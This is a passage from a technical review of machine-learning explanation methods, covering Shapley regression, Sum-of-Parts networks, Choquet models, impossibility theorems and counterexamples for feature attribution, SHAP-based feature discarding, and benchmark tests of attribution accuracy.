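| Shapley Regression | 0.941 | 0.933 | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Neural network | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.938 | 0.988 |
| Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.860 | 0.953 | 0.985 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.884 | 0.793 | 0.974 | 0.914 |
| Random forest | 0.804 | 0.613 | 0.995 | 0.962 |

Shapley Regression had the highest sensitivity, which matters most when screening for a disease that doctors often miss. But it detected about two more of the 29 APDS patients than logistic regression, which had a slightly higher AUC. The model is competitive on these results, though Alsaidi and colleagues say that the size of the cohort limits the conclusions about prediction.

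They chose pairs after testing other orders of interaction on eight public health, finance and farming datasets. With ridge regularization, pairs gave the best accuracy on three of the eight. On three others, the best choice was no interactions, which is ordinary logistic regression.

A clinical expert reviewed the 20 phenotypes with the largest positive coefficients and recognized 18 as signs of APDS, including immunodeficiency, an enlarged spleen and swollen lymph nodes. The other two were rhonchi (rattling sounds in the lungs), which the expert linked to the patients' frequent infections, and tetanus. None of the patients had tetanus, but the software had recorded it as a phenotype because their notes mentioned vaccinations. A doctor can spot such an error at a glance, which is a good argument for readable models. The error also shows that a coefficient can describe exactly how a model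 uses a feature even when that feature is not a sign of the disease.

The coefficient I(i) is a phenotype's effect on the log-odds, averaged over contexts that contain, on average, half of the other phenotypes. The paper describes it as the phenotype's independent contribution, like a coefficient in ordinary logistic regression, but in the formula above a phenotype also changes the pair terms. Suppose that a phenotype has a coefficient of 1 and an interaction of 0.3 with each of ten others. For a patient who has only this phenotype, its effect on the log-odds is 1 − ½ × 10 × 0.3 = −0.5, so it lowers the patient's risk despite its positive coefficient. Half of the other phenotypes is 1,281, which is more than any patient is likely to have. A doctor would learn more from the effect of each phenotype among the combinations that patients actually have, which can be computed from the same model.

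The interactions call for even more caution. Five core signs of APDS had mostly negative interactions with other phenotypes, which the researchers interpret as overlap, meaning that once a patient has an enlarged spleen, further signs add little. This is medically plausible, but 222 patients cannot determine the roughly 3.3 million coefficients needed for all pairs of 2,563 phenotypes. The ridge penalty selects one solution out of many that fit equally well. To screen out unstable interactions, the researchers kept those that were non-zero in at least 70% of the five training runs, but ridge regularization rarely makes a coefficient exactly zero, so nearly every interaction would pass.

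They also offer a theoretical guarantee of stable explanations, which is that if the coefficients as a whole are within some distance of the truth, each one is too. This is true but doesn't help much, because the penalty limits the size of the coefficients, not their distance from the truth.

### How Sum-of-Parts works

Weights on pairs of pixels would explain very little about a photograph, so models for images need larger groups. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study what they call self-attributing neural networks, which calculate their output as a weighted sum over feature groups:

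f(x) = the sum, for i = 1 to m, of θᵢ(x) × h(the features of x in group Gᵢ)

Here h is a network that receives only the features in one group, and θᵢ(x) is the group score. Earlier networks of this kind used single features, fixed image patches or one selected part of the input as groups. Sum-of-Parts learns its groups in three steps.

1. A group generator reads the whole input and produces up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the features. For images the features are small patches, and for text they are tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups can overlap.
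2. The backbone, an existing model whose parameters stay frozen, makes a separate prediction from each group, with everything outside the group set to zero.
3. A group selector gives each group a score. The scores are nonnegative and add up to 1, and many are exactly zero. The output is the average of the group predictions, weighted by the scores.

Training adjusts the generator and the selector so that the final prediction is accurate. Nobody tells the method which groups are correct.

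### What the theorems prove

The argument for using groups is based on two theorems about insertion error. Inserting a set of features S into an all-zero input changes the model's output. The insertion error for S is the gap between this true change and the sum of the scores for the groups that S fully contains. The total insertion error adds up these gaps over all possible sets.

The smallest example is the function x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), whose two terms share feature 2. With one score per feature, the lowest possible total error is 2, and only the scores 0, 1 and 0 achieve it. Features 1 and 3 therefore score zero, although removing either one halves the output. The Shapley values, 1/2, 1 and 1/2, have a total error of 4, the same as scoring every feature zero. Attributing a contribution of 1 to each of the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} reduces the error to zero.

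You et al. prove that the same holds more generally. For two products that share a third of all the features, no set of single-feature scores can bring the total error below a certain bound, which they calculate by linear programming. For any polynomial whose terms involve m different feature sets, m groups are enough for zero error in both insertion and deletion. The groups are these feature sets, and their contributions are the interaction coefficients. Interaction coefficients always give an exact reconstruction, and the result for m groups is a special case of this.

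The negative theorem is correct, but the paper concludes too much from it. It describes per-feature models as fundamentally unable to model high-dimensional data, partly because the bound seems to grow exponentially with the number of features. That growth is a conjecture, based on curves fitted to cases with up to 20 features. More importantly, the error is summed over all sets of features, and the number of sets also grows exponentially. With 18 features, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 sets, an average below 0.0005. The average is this low because both products are zero for almost every set, and scores of zero produce no error on those sets.

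The theorem also concerns the explanation, not the accuracy of the prediction. The scores in a self-attributing network can change with the input, so a per-feature model could calculate the right answer for each input and divide it equally among the features. Its scores would fail the insertion test even though every prediction was correct.

The positive theorem also does not apply directly to Sum-of-Parts. It shows that suitable groups exist, but not that training will find them, and a polynomial can have too many terms to list. The method's scores also add up to 1, so it can only average the groups' predictions. If the backbone is x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃, each of the two groups produces a prediction of 1, and their average is 1 when the correct output is 2. This matters less in classification, where the model only has to rank the right class first. The theorems are a good reason to try groups, but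 the evidence for this particular method has to come from experiments.

### Results on images, maps and text

The experiments used three datasets. ImageNet-S contains photographs with outlines of the main object, CosmoGrid contains simulated maps of matter in the universe, and MultiRC contains passages with questions and answers that the model classifies as correct or incorrect. To turn methods such as SHAP into self-attributing models, the researchers kept the 20% of features with the highest scores and gave only those to the backbone. FRESH, an existing method, also predicts from one selected group of features, and RISE scores features by covering random parts of the input.

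| Model | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, mean squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| SHAP, top 20% | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| FRESH | 53.7% | not applicable | 38.6% |
| RISE, top 20% | 73.2% | 0.036 | 36.6% |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error among the self-attributing models on the first two datasets and tied with RISE on the third. But its error on photographs and on maps was almost three times that of the original backbone, so users give up substantial accuracy on images to get the explanation.

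The comparison with SHAP also favours Sum-of-Parts because it can combine up to 20 groups and so use much more of the image than a single group of 20%. Its error on ImageNet-S was six percentage points higher with two groups than with five, and using more than five helped little. The results therefore show that several groups predict better than one, but they are weak evidence that SHAP identified the wrong features.

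The groups overlapped more with the outlined objects than any other method's groups did (0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.51 for the next best). This makes them easier to recognize but, as with the outlines used to test O-Shap, doesn't show that they are more faithful. In a test with 100 images, people tried to guess the model's prediction from its explanations for four classes, and no method clearly did best.

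### Testing "faithful by construction"

Weiqiu You and colleagues call the explanations of self-attributing networks faithful by construction. This is true in one respect, because the group predictions, multiplied by their scores, add up exactly to the output. Sum-of-Parts therefore gets a perfect result on fidelity, which measures whether the contributions add up to the prediction, while none of the post-hoc methods do. But a model with a single group that contains every feature and has a score of 1 would also get a perfect result, and its explanation would be worthless because it wouldn't distinguish between features.

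One of those parts is the backbone. The explanation for a photograph might assign 30% of the weight to a group of patches that show a dog's head, but it does not show how the backbone gets from those patches to "beagle". The score also does not measure what any single patch contributes, for the reasons that apply to any group weight.

A more serious gap is that the generator and selector read the input before they choose the groups and scores, and the explanation leaves this step out. Consider a model with three on/off features that calculates

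f = x₁ × x₂ + (1 − x₁) × x₃

with {2} and {3} as its groups and x₁ and 1 − x₁ as their scores. This fits the definition of a self-attributing network. At (1, 1, 0), group {2} has a score of 1 and accounts for the whole output of 1. Feature 1 is in neither group, yet switching it off changes the output to 0. The explanation adds up exactly and omits a feature that the output depends on. In Sum-of-Parts, likewise, a patch outside every group can affect the prediction by changing which groups the generator chooses.

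Earlier work on related models had found similar problems. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that when one part of a model selects features and another predicts from them, the selected features may not always explain the prediction faithfully. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) points out that a selector trained together with the predictor can encode the answer in its choice of features. For example, it could keep the top left corner of every dog picture and the top right corner of every cat picture, and the predictor could learn to classify by the corner's position instead of its content.

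Sum-of-Parts has some protection against this because its backbone is frozen and cannot learn such a code. The researchers also tested for one by training separate models to guess a photograph's class from the shapes of the groups alone. With 1,000 classes, random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. A convolutional network, a common type of image model, was right 0.10% of the time for Sum-of-Parts, compared with 13.4% for the leakiest of the other methods. However, a simple linear model reached 2.62% for Sum-of-Parts, about 26 times chance. The shapes therefore carry some information about the class, but far too little to explain the method's accuracy.

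The test does not cover the scores. *Have We Learned to Explain?* notes that learned coefficients, like learned selections, can encode the answer. The selector in Sum-of-Parts calculates the scores from the backbone's internal representations of all the groups, so it could identify the right class from all of them together and give most of the weight to a few groups whose predictions match it. The explanation would present those few groups as the basis for the decision. A direct way to measure this dependence would be to replace patches outside the groups and check whether the groups, scores and output stay the same.

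Deletion tests also show why a group's score does not measure what would be lost by removing the group. On MultiRC, Sum-of-Parts had the worst deletion result of all the methods, because its prediction held up best as the researchers removed the features it had ranked highest. They explain that other groups make up for the missing ones, and argue that the test unfairly rewards models that depend on very few features. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that a group with a score of 0.3 may be entirely replaceable.

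### Voids and clusters

Sum-of-Parts produces local explanations because the groups and scores change with each input. To make a global claim, an analyst has to sort the groups into types and average their scores, as the researchers did with cosmologists. The cosmologists wanted to know which structures a neural network uses to infer Ωm (the average density of matter) and σ8 (how unevenly matter is spread) from CosmoGrid maps, which come from simulations where both values are known. They distinguished voids, large regions of below-average density, from clusters, small regions of very high density.

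When the model used voids, they had an average weight of 50.7% in predicting Ωm and 41.5% in predicting σ8. For clusters, the figures were 34.0% and 28.5%. The greater weight of voids agrees with earlier research on maps with little noise. The result for clusters is less certain. DebugML, the research group's blog, reported that clusters had higher weights for σ8 in the 2023 version of the method, but in the 2025 paper they have higher weights for Ωm. The result may therefore reflect the explanation method rather than the universe.

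These weights describe the Sum-of-Parts model, not how the original network it was built on used voids. The Sum-of-Parts model processes the maps in pieces and makes different predictions, with a mean squared error of 0.025 compared with 0.009 for the original network. An organization that wants to explain a model it already uses would have to replace it with the Sum-of-Parts version for the explanation to apply.

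### Which limits apply to the Choquet model

A Choquet model on ordinary tabular data avoids most of these problems. It has no opaque backbone and no generator that reads the input first. One capacity applies to every case, so it describes the model globally without averaging over a dataset. The effect of a feature still varies with the input, as with the applicant's income and guarantor, but anyone can work out how from the capacity. The weights explain the model that makes the decisions if that is the Choquet model itself, but if it was trained to imitate a neural network, they explain only the imitation, as with Sum-of-Parts.

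These advantages depend on each feature measuring what its name describes. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) classifies images using two layers of Choquet integrals. The inputs are scores for concepts such as "tail" or "muzzle", computed by CLIP, a neural network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The first layer combines these scores into eight intermediate values, and the second turns those into scores for each class. Accuracy was about the same as that of other interpretable models.

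The Shapley values follow directly from the weights, with each pair's weight split equally between its two concepts. Users can also remove a concept after training by setting every weight that involves it to zero. On standard tests of bias, removing misleading concepts this way worked about as well as methods that need retraining or extra labels.

But CLIP mixes related concepts together. Its score for "tail" also rises for pictures that show only a cat's face, because tails, hair and muzzles tend to occur together. Removing "tail" from the model therefore removes some information about faces and can leave information about tails in the other scores. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) suggests a similar explanation for its own results with self-explaining models for graphs, such as networks of atoms in a molecule. The models' explanations may be faithful to the concepts in the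 last layer but not to the input. The weights in CHOQOLATE show exactly how the model uses the score called "tail", but not whether that score reflects a tail in the picture.

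## Proofs and counterexamples: when importance scores do not reveal what a model does

Importance scores can give wrong answers to simple questions about a model, such as whether the output would rise if a feature rose, or whether we could drop a feature without changing the output. This can happen even if every feature measures what its name describes and the software computes every score exactly. Several papers prove that we cannot, in general, answer such questions from the scores, and most of the proofs concern the Shapley value. Whether interaction coefficients, learned context weights or group scores do better depends on which assumptions each proof needs.

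### Three models with the same score

A loan applicant might want to know whether more savings would raise a model's rating of her application. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine how well anyone could answer such a question from importance scores alone.

They treat it as a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the rating rises with savings near the applicant's current level, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that takes the applicant's scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, with or without a coin toss. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both figures are for the model on which the test does worst. A coin toss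 gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1, so for pure guessing the two add up to 1. The theorem says that no test based on these scores can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It applies to every scoring method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get in a model containing only its own function. SHAP with marginal removal has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a reference input to the case being explained.

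The theorem also requires that some of the baseline data lie away from the applicant's value, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of modest size meet the second requirement.

A model with one feature is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the applicant's value is 1/2. Completeness then requires the feature's score to equal the model's output for this applicant minus its average output.

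| Model | Output below 0 | Output above 0 | Output at 1/2 | Average output | Score | If the feature rises from 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | output rises |
| B | 1 + 3x | 1 − x | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | output falls |
| C | 1/2 + 2x | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | no change |

A test that uses only the score of 1/2 must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability for all three models. If that probability is p for model B, it is also p for model A, so the test's sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. Bending the line far from the applicant changes the average output, and therefore the score, but not the model's behaviour near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore pair any local behaviour with any score. The argument extends by linearity to models with more features, because such a model may depend on only one of them.

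This example also applies to the newer methods. All three models have the same value function v at this input, 0 with no features and 1/2 with the feature known, so any score calculated from v, including every interaction coefficient, is the same for all three. Learned context weights give up completeness, but a single feature has only one context, so there is nothing to reweight. A network such as Sum-of-Parts calculates its group predictions from one input with parts set to zero, so these predictions also do not determine its behaviour at neighbouring inputs. These are inferences from the definitions, since the theorem covers only complete and linear methods.

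Looking at many inputs helps much more. In the theorem, the test can use the scores for only one applicant. A plot of the feature's score for every applicant would show a rising line for model A, a peak at 0 for model B and a line that levels off for model C. This works because the models have no interactions. A global bar chart does not help, because a model that returns x and one that returns −x both have a mean absolute SHAP value of 1/2.

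### Worst cases, typical cases and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues also look at average performance, since trained models might behave better than functions constructed as counterexamples. For a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's slope at the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks but not on images. For people who use SHAP, these results matter more than the worst-case theorem.

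The paper also cites a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a criterion is either in force or not, and the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. The inference is still unsafe. Suppose the result v is 0 with no criteria, −1 with criterion 1 alone, 0 with criterion 2 alone and 1 with both. Criterion 1 has a Shapley value of zero, yet dropping it from the full set changes the result from 1 to 0.

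The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question and run the model on nearby inputs. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, we can try n random values of that feature within a range δ. If the model's slope never exceeds L and the smallest change that counts is ε, this test has a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, twenty runs of the model give a sensitivity of about 99%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs by the paper's estimate. SHAP also takes many runs, since the paper's SHAP scores for tabular data average over 100 background rows and 500 feature subsets for each input.

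### Rules for sharing and reasons for explaining

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues more broadly that Shapley's axioms describe a fair division of a total, but people want explanations for other reasons. They want to understand why one thing happened instead of another, learn how to get a different result, or judge whether a model is acceptable.

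The paper questions the axiom that scores add when value functions add. The game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. Without this axiom, we could divide the total equally among all features that are not dummies. In a linear model, equal division would give a feature with a tiny coefficient the same score as one with a huge coefficient, so the axiom is useful there. But for the earlier product of independent, mean-zero features, the Shapley value also divides the total equally and is just as uninformative.

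A beetle example illustrates the first reason for wanting an explanation. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations, and this beetle has both. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, people prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. With absent features set to 0, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. This ranking agrees with Lipton's account, but each mutation gets credit even though removing it alone would not change the wings.

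Someone who wants a different result faces the same problem as in Bilodeau's theorem. Suppose a model returns 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature's score is +2. The person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but 2 is the highest possible output.

Human error is a further problem in audits. The paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Researchers have also shown that people can build models for which such explanations are misleading.

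A defender of the Shapley value can reply that it works well for one purpose, dividing the gap between a given prediction and the average. The paper accepts the Shapley value in narrow settings where it has a clear interpretation, so the paper's examples are best read as an objection to using one score for every purpose.

Some of the newer methods do help with the beetle. The interaction coefficients are +1 for the temperature with either mutation and −1 for all three together. The temperature belongs to every set with a non-zero coefficient, which shows that nothing happens without it. Leave-one-out gives 1 to the temperature and 0 to each mutation, as Lipton would want. But learning weights by minimizing the prediction recovery error would not reliably lead to leave-one-out, because leave-one-out ranks the features in the same order as the Shapley value. If we make the two mutations a group,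 it gets the same score as the temperature, 1/2, which correctly reflects that "some mutation" is equally necessary. None of these scores would help the person with x = 1.

### When an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at the case's values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

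They show that an irrelevant feature can outscore a relevant one. One of the smallest examples comes from a follow-up paper, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, and has two on/off features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Take the case (1, 1), with output 3. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 3, so {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, v is 2.5 with nothing known, 3 with x₁ known, 3.5 with x₂ known and 3 with both known. The Shapley values are:

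x₁: ½ × (3 − 2.5) + ½ × (3 − 3.5) = 0

x₂: ½ × (3.5 − 2.5) + ½ × (3 − 3) = 0.5

The feature that settles the prediction gets nothing, and the feature that makes no difference to it gets all the credit.

The outputs in this example are class labels, so renumbering class 4 would change the scores. But the problem would remain if the outputs were predicted days in hospital. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar examples in which the features and outputs take continuous values and the output never jumps.

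The problem also occurs in published models. Huang and Marques-Silva examined two decision trees and found that an irrelevant feature had a larger score, ignoring signs, than some relevant feature in 151 of 768 possible cases for one tree and 82 of 486 for the other. The first tree is a medical one. For one patient over the age of five, age and the absence of vomiting together guaranteed the predicted class, as did age and area of residence. Petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, belonged to neither set, yet their absence had a score of −0.143, about three times the size of vomiting's 0.045. The calculations treat every combination of features as equally likely, so the proportion among real patients could be quite different.

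A defender of the Shapley value can say that logical relevance and average contribution are different quantities. Someone who knows nothing about x₁ and learns that x₂ is 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 2.5 to 3.5. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and argue that a feature should get no credit if changing the prediction never requires changing that feature. Their argument seems right for a person who wants to know what settled their own case, whom a score of zero for x₁ would badly mislead, but wrong for a global explanation. When x₁ is 0, the output is 0 or 4 depending on x₂, so the model uses x₂ and the global score for x₂ should not be zero.

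What the newer weights show about relevance is again a matter of inference:

- Interaction coefficients allow us to recover v for every set. In a yes/no classifier where every combination of features can occur, an average output of exactly 1 or 0 means that the known features are sufficient, so the full list of coefficients determines which features are relevant. With numerical outputs it may not, because an average of 3 could come from outputs of 2 and 4.
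- Leave-one-out never gives credit to an irrelevant feature, because the other features always include a sufficient set. In the example it gives −0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. WeightedSHAP would also rank x₁ first here if leave-one-out were among its candidates, since knowing x₁ alone recovers the prediction exactly. But leave-one-out can also give zero to relevant features, as it does to both features in the OR model.
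- Group scores can leave out a relevant feature. In the earlier network that calculates x₁·x₂ + (1 − x₁)·x₃, the only minimal sufficient set at (1, 1, 0) is {x₁, x₂}, but x₁ belongs to no group.

### Scores built from sufficient sets

Two years later, the same researchers concluded that the fault lay in the value function. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its score is always zero. In the two-feature example, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Renaming the classes no longer changes the scores.

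This repair solves the problem it was designed for but does not recover all the information that the Shapley value loses. At (1, 1), only the full set is sufficient in the AND model, while either feature alone is sufficient in the OR model. The new v therefore matches the old one in both models, and every feature still scores 1/2.

Checking all possible inputs for sufficiency is too slow for complex models, so the researchers' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of cases. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled case that matches on those features has the same prediction. This creates a problem that also arises with conditional removal. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the sample, each feature is sufficient on its own, and all of them get the same score. nuSHAP can treat nearly equal values as matching, but someone has to decide how close they must be.

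Létoffé and colleagues compared the five features ranked highest by nuSHAP with the five ranked highest by SHAP, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small decision tree on the iris flower dataset, 0.37 for logistic regression on census data and almost zero for images of digits. They describe these results as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the simplest models. The comparison shows that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice, but it doesn't show which ranking is better.

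A value function that is always 0 or 1 also gives no credit to a set that is almost sufficient. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) addresses this by counting adversarial examples, defined as inputs that change the prediction by altering a minimal set of features. Its value function measures how many of these inputs become impossible when the features in S are fixed. In an example with three features, one such input changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Fixing either feature in a pair rules out that pair's inputs, so the Shapley formula gives each feature half of them. Features 1, 2 and 3 therefore get 2.5, 1.5 and 3 (up to a constant factor). The 0-or-1 value function would give each feature 1/3, because any two of the three are sufficient for the prediction.

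Another approach, formal feature attribution, scores a feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. It can rank features differently from the repaired Shapley value. Another patient in the medical tree has four minimal sufficient sets: petechiae alone, age with vomiting, age with neck stiffness, and age with three other features. Age is in three of the four sets and petechiae in one, so formal feature attribution gives 0.75 to age and 0.25 to petechiae. The Shapley formula with the 0-or-1 value function gives about 0.26 to age and 0.57 to petechiae. A logical definition of relevance therefore determines which features get zero, but not how to rank the rest.

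All of these scores explain single predictions. The repaired Shapley values are never negative, so we could average them over a dataset without taking absolute values. In the two-feature model, this would give 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂, whereas their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.5 and 1. The two averages rank the features in opposite orders because the first measures how much each feature determines the prediction, while the second measures how much it changes the output.

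### When a near-zero average allows us to drop a feature

Researchers often use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features to discard. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) ask whether a feature can be safely discarded when this value is zero. They call discarding a feature safe if the model's output on real data depends only on the other features. A feature that is safe to discard in this sense may still carry information about the outcome.

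With marginal removal, a SHAP value of zero does not show that a feature has no effect on the model's output. In one counterexample, the values of two features always lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring clearly varies with feature 1, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point. This is possible because marginal removal also uses inputs off the ring, and the outputs there can cancel the effect of feature 1 on the ring.

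A table with six cells can do the same. Let feature 1 take the values a, b and c, and let feature 2 be off or on. Only four of the six combinations occur, all equally often.

| Feature 1 | Output with feature 2 off | Output with feature 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | −7 (never occurs) |
| c | −1 | 7 (never occurs) |

In the case (b, off), the output is 1, and the average output is 0. If only feature 1 is known, v is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−7) = −1, and if only feature 2 is known, v is 0. The SHAP value of feature 1 is therefore ½ × (−1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0. It is also zero in the other three cases that occur, while feature 2 has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1/2. Yet on real data the output depends only on feature 1, so an analyst who used these scores to select features would discard the wrong one.

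Bhattacharjee and colleagues restore the guarantee by including the missing combinations. Their extended distribution keeps each feature's range of values but makes the features independent of one another. They prove that a model's output on this wider set of inputs can be computed without a feature if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every input in the set.

The proof writes the SHAP value as an average of v over sets that contain the feature minus an average over sets that don't. The second average does not depend on the feature's value. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first cannot depend on the feature's value either. The hard part is showing that the first average completely determines the model, and therefore that the model cannot depend on the feature.

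For values that are small but not zero, there is a bound. Suppose that a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and that a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε when both the SHAP values and the average use the extended distribution. Then some function g that ignores the feature satisfies:

mean of (f − g)² < d² × ε

Interaction coefficients give a short derivation of the factor d². With independent features, the functions that make up the model are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up. A feature's SHAP value is the sum of the functions that involve it, each divided by the number of features in its set, which is at most d. Dropping those functions therefore changes the model by an amount whose mean square is at most d² times that of the SHAP value. The SHAP value is at most 1 in absolute value, so its mean square is at most ε.

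In practice the bound is weak. With ten features, guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 requires a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.000025 or less. The error is also an average over the extended distribution. If real cases make up 1% of that distribution, the average error on them could be a hundred times larger. A mean absolute SHAP value of exactly zero avoids this problem because the extended distribution covers every real case.

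Before running SHAP, the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately to break the correlations between features. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, with an added term for sampling error, even if its estimates are far from the true SHAP values. The guarantee applies only to small scores. In the six-cell table, feature 2 still has a large score after shuffling because of combinations of feature values that never occur in the original data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better ways to select features and offer this one for people who already use SHAP.

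One alternative is leave-one-out with marginal removal on the original data. It compares the model's output with the average output when the feature takes random values and the others stay fixed. That average is a function that ignores the feature, so the mean square of the leave-one-out score equals the mean squared error from using that function instead of the model on real cases. This equality follows directly from the definition and needs no factor of d² or shuffling. Giving up the efficiency axiom clearly helps here. The equality does not extend to learned weights in general, because an algorithm that minimizes another error may choose different weights.

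Interaction coefficients also show the problem in the table. At (b, off), feature 1 has a coefficient of −1 and the pair has a coefficient of 2. These cancel only when the Shapley value adds half of the pair's coefficient to feature 1's own. If every coefficient involving a feature is zero in every real case, discarding the feature is safe, for the same reason as with leave-one-out. Group scores can't show that discarding a feature is safe, because a feature that belongs to no group can still affect the output, as in the earlier network.

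## Controlled experiments: importance scores tested against known model behaviour

Proofs and counterexamples show that importance scores can mislead, but not how often they do so in practice. To measure that, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They can write the model's rule themselves, add an input that has no effect on the output, edit one word of a sentence, or remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. In most of these designs, researchers have to decide what the right scores are, and their choice can determine which method performs best.

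### Models with a known rule

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that each one follows a simple rule exactly. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, a yes/no feature switches the weight of a numerical feature, as when salary counts for more in a young applicant's credit score than in an older one's. In a third, a yes/no feature cancels a numerical one. The researchers defined reference scores for each rule and measured each method's mean squared error against them on 1,000 cases.

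| Method | Weighted sum | Switched weight | Cancellation | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (sampled) | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kernel SHAP and the sampled Shapley value estimate the same quantity, so the gap between them is estimation error. But even an exact Shapley value would not have zero error on every test. Suppose that x has a weight of 1 when the switch is off and 3 when it is on, and that absent features are set to 0. With x = 1 and the switch on, the output is 3. The Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for the switch, while the reference scores are 3 and 0, because Lee and colleagues add the switch first, when it changes nothing. For the cancellation network they use the opposite order and add the numerical feature first. Both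 choices are sensible, but each uses a single order, while the Shapley value averages over all orders, so part of its measured error comes from this difference in definition.

The reference scores for AND and OR raise a similar problem. When all the inputs are true, both models have the same reference scores, which divide the same total equally among the inputs. A method that gave AND and OR different scores would therefore be penalized for distinguishing them.

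The benchmark is most convincing when the right answer is undisputed. In one classifier, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they don't affect the prediction. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input, should assign these features zero importance, but its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a popular software library that applied a normalization step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

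### Two right answers for one prediction

Even a simple rule can have more than one correct explanation. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) describe a rule for rating film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these.

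A review with both "nice" and "good" gets 0.7. "Nice" alone is enough for that rating, so one correct explanation lists only that word. The Shapley value gives 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", which is also defensible, because without "nice" the rating would still be 0.6. The two explanations differ more for a review with "nice" and "very good". Only "very" and "good" are needed for its rating of 0.9, but the Shapley value gives 0.367 to "nice" and 0.116 to "very".

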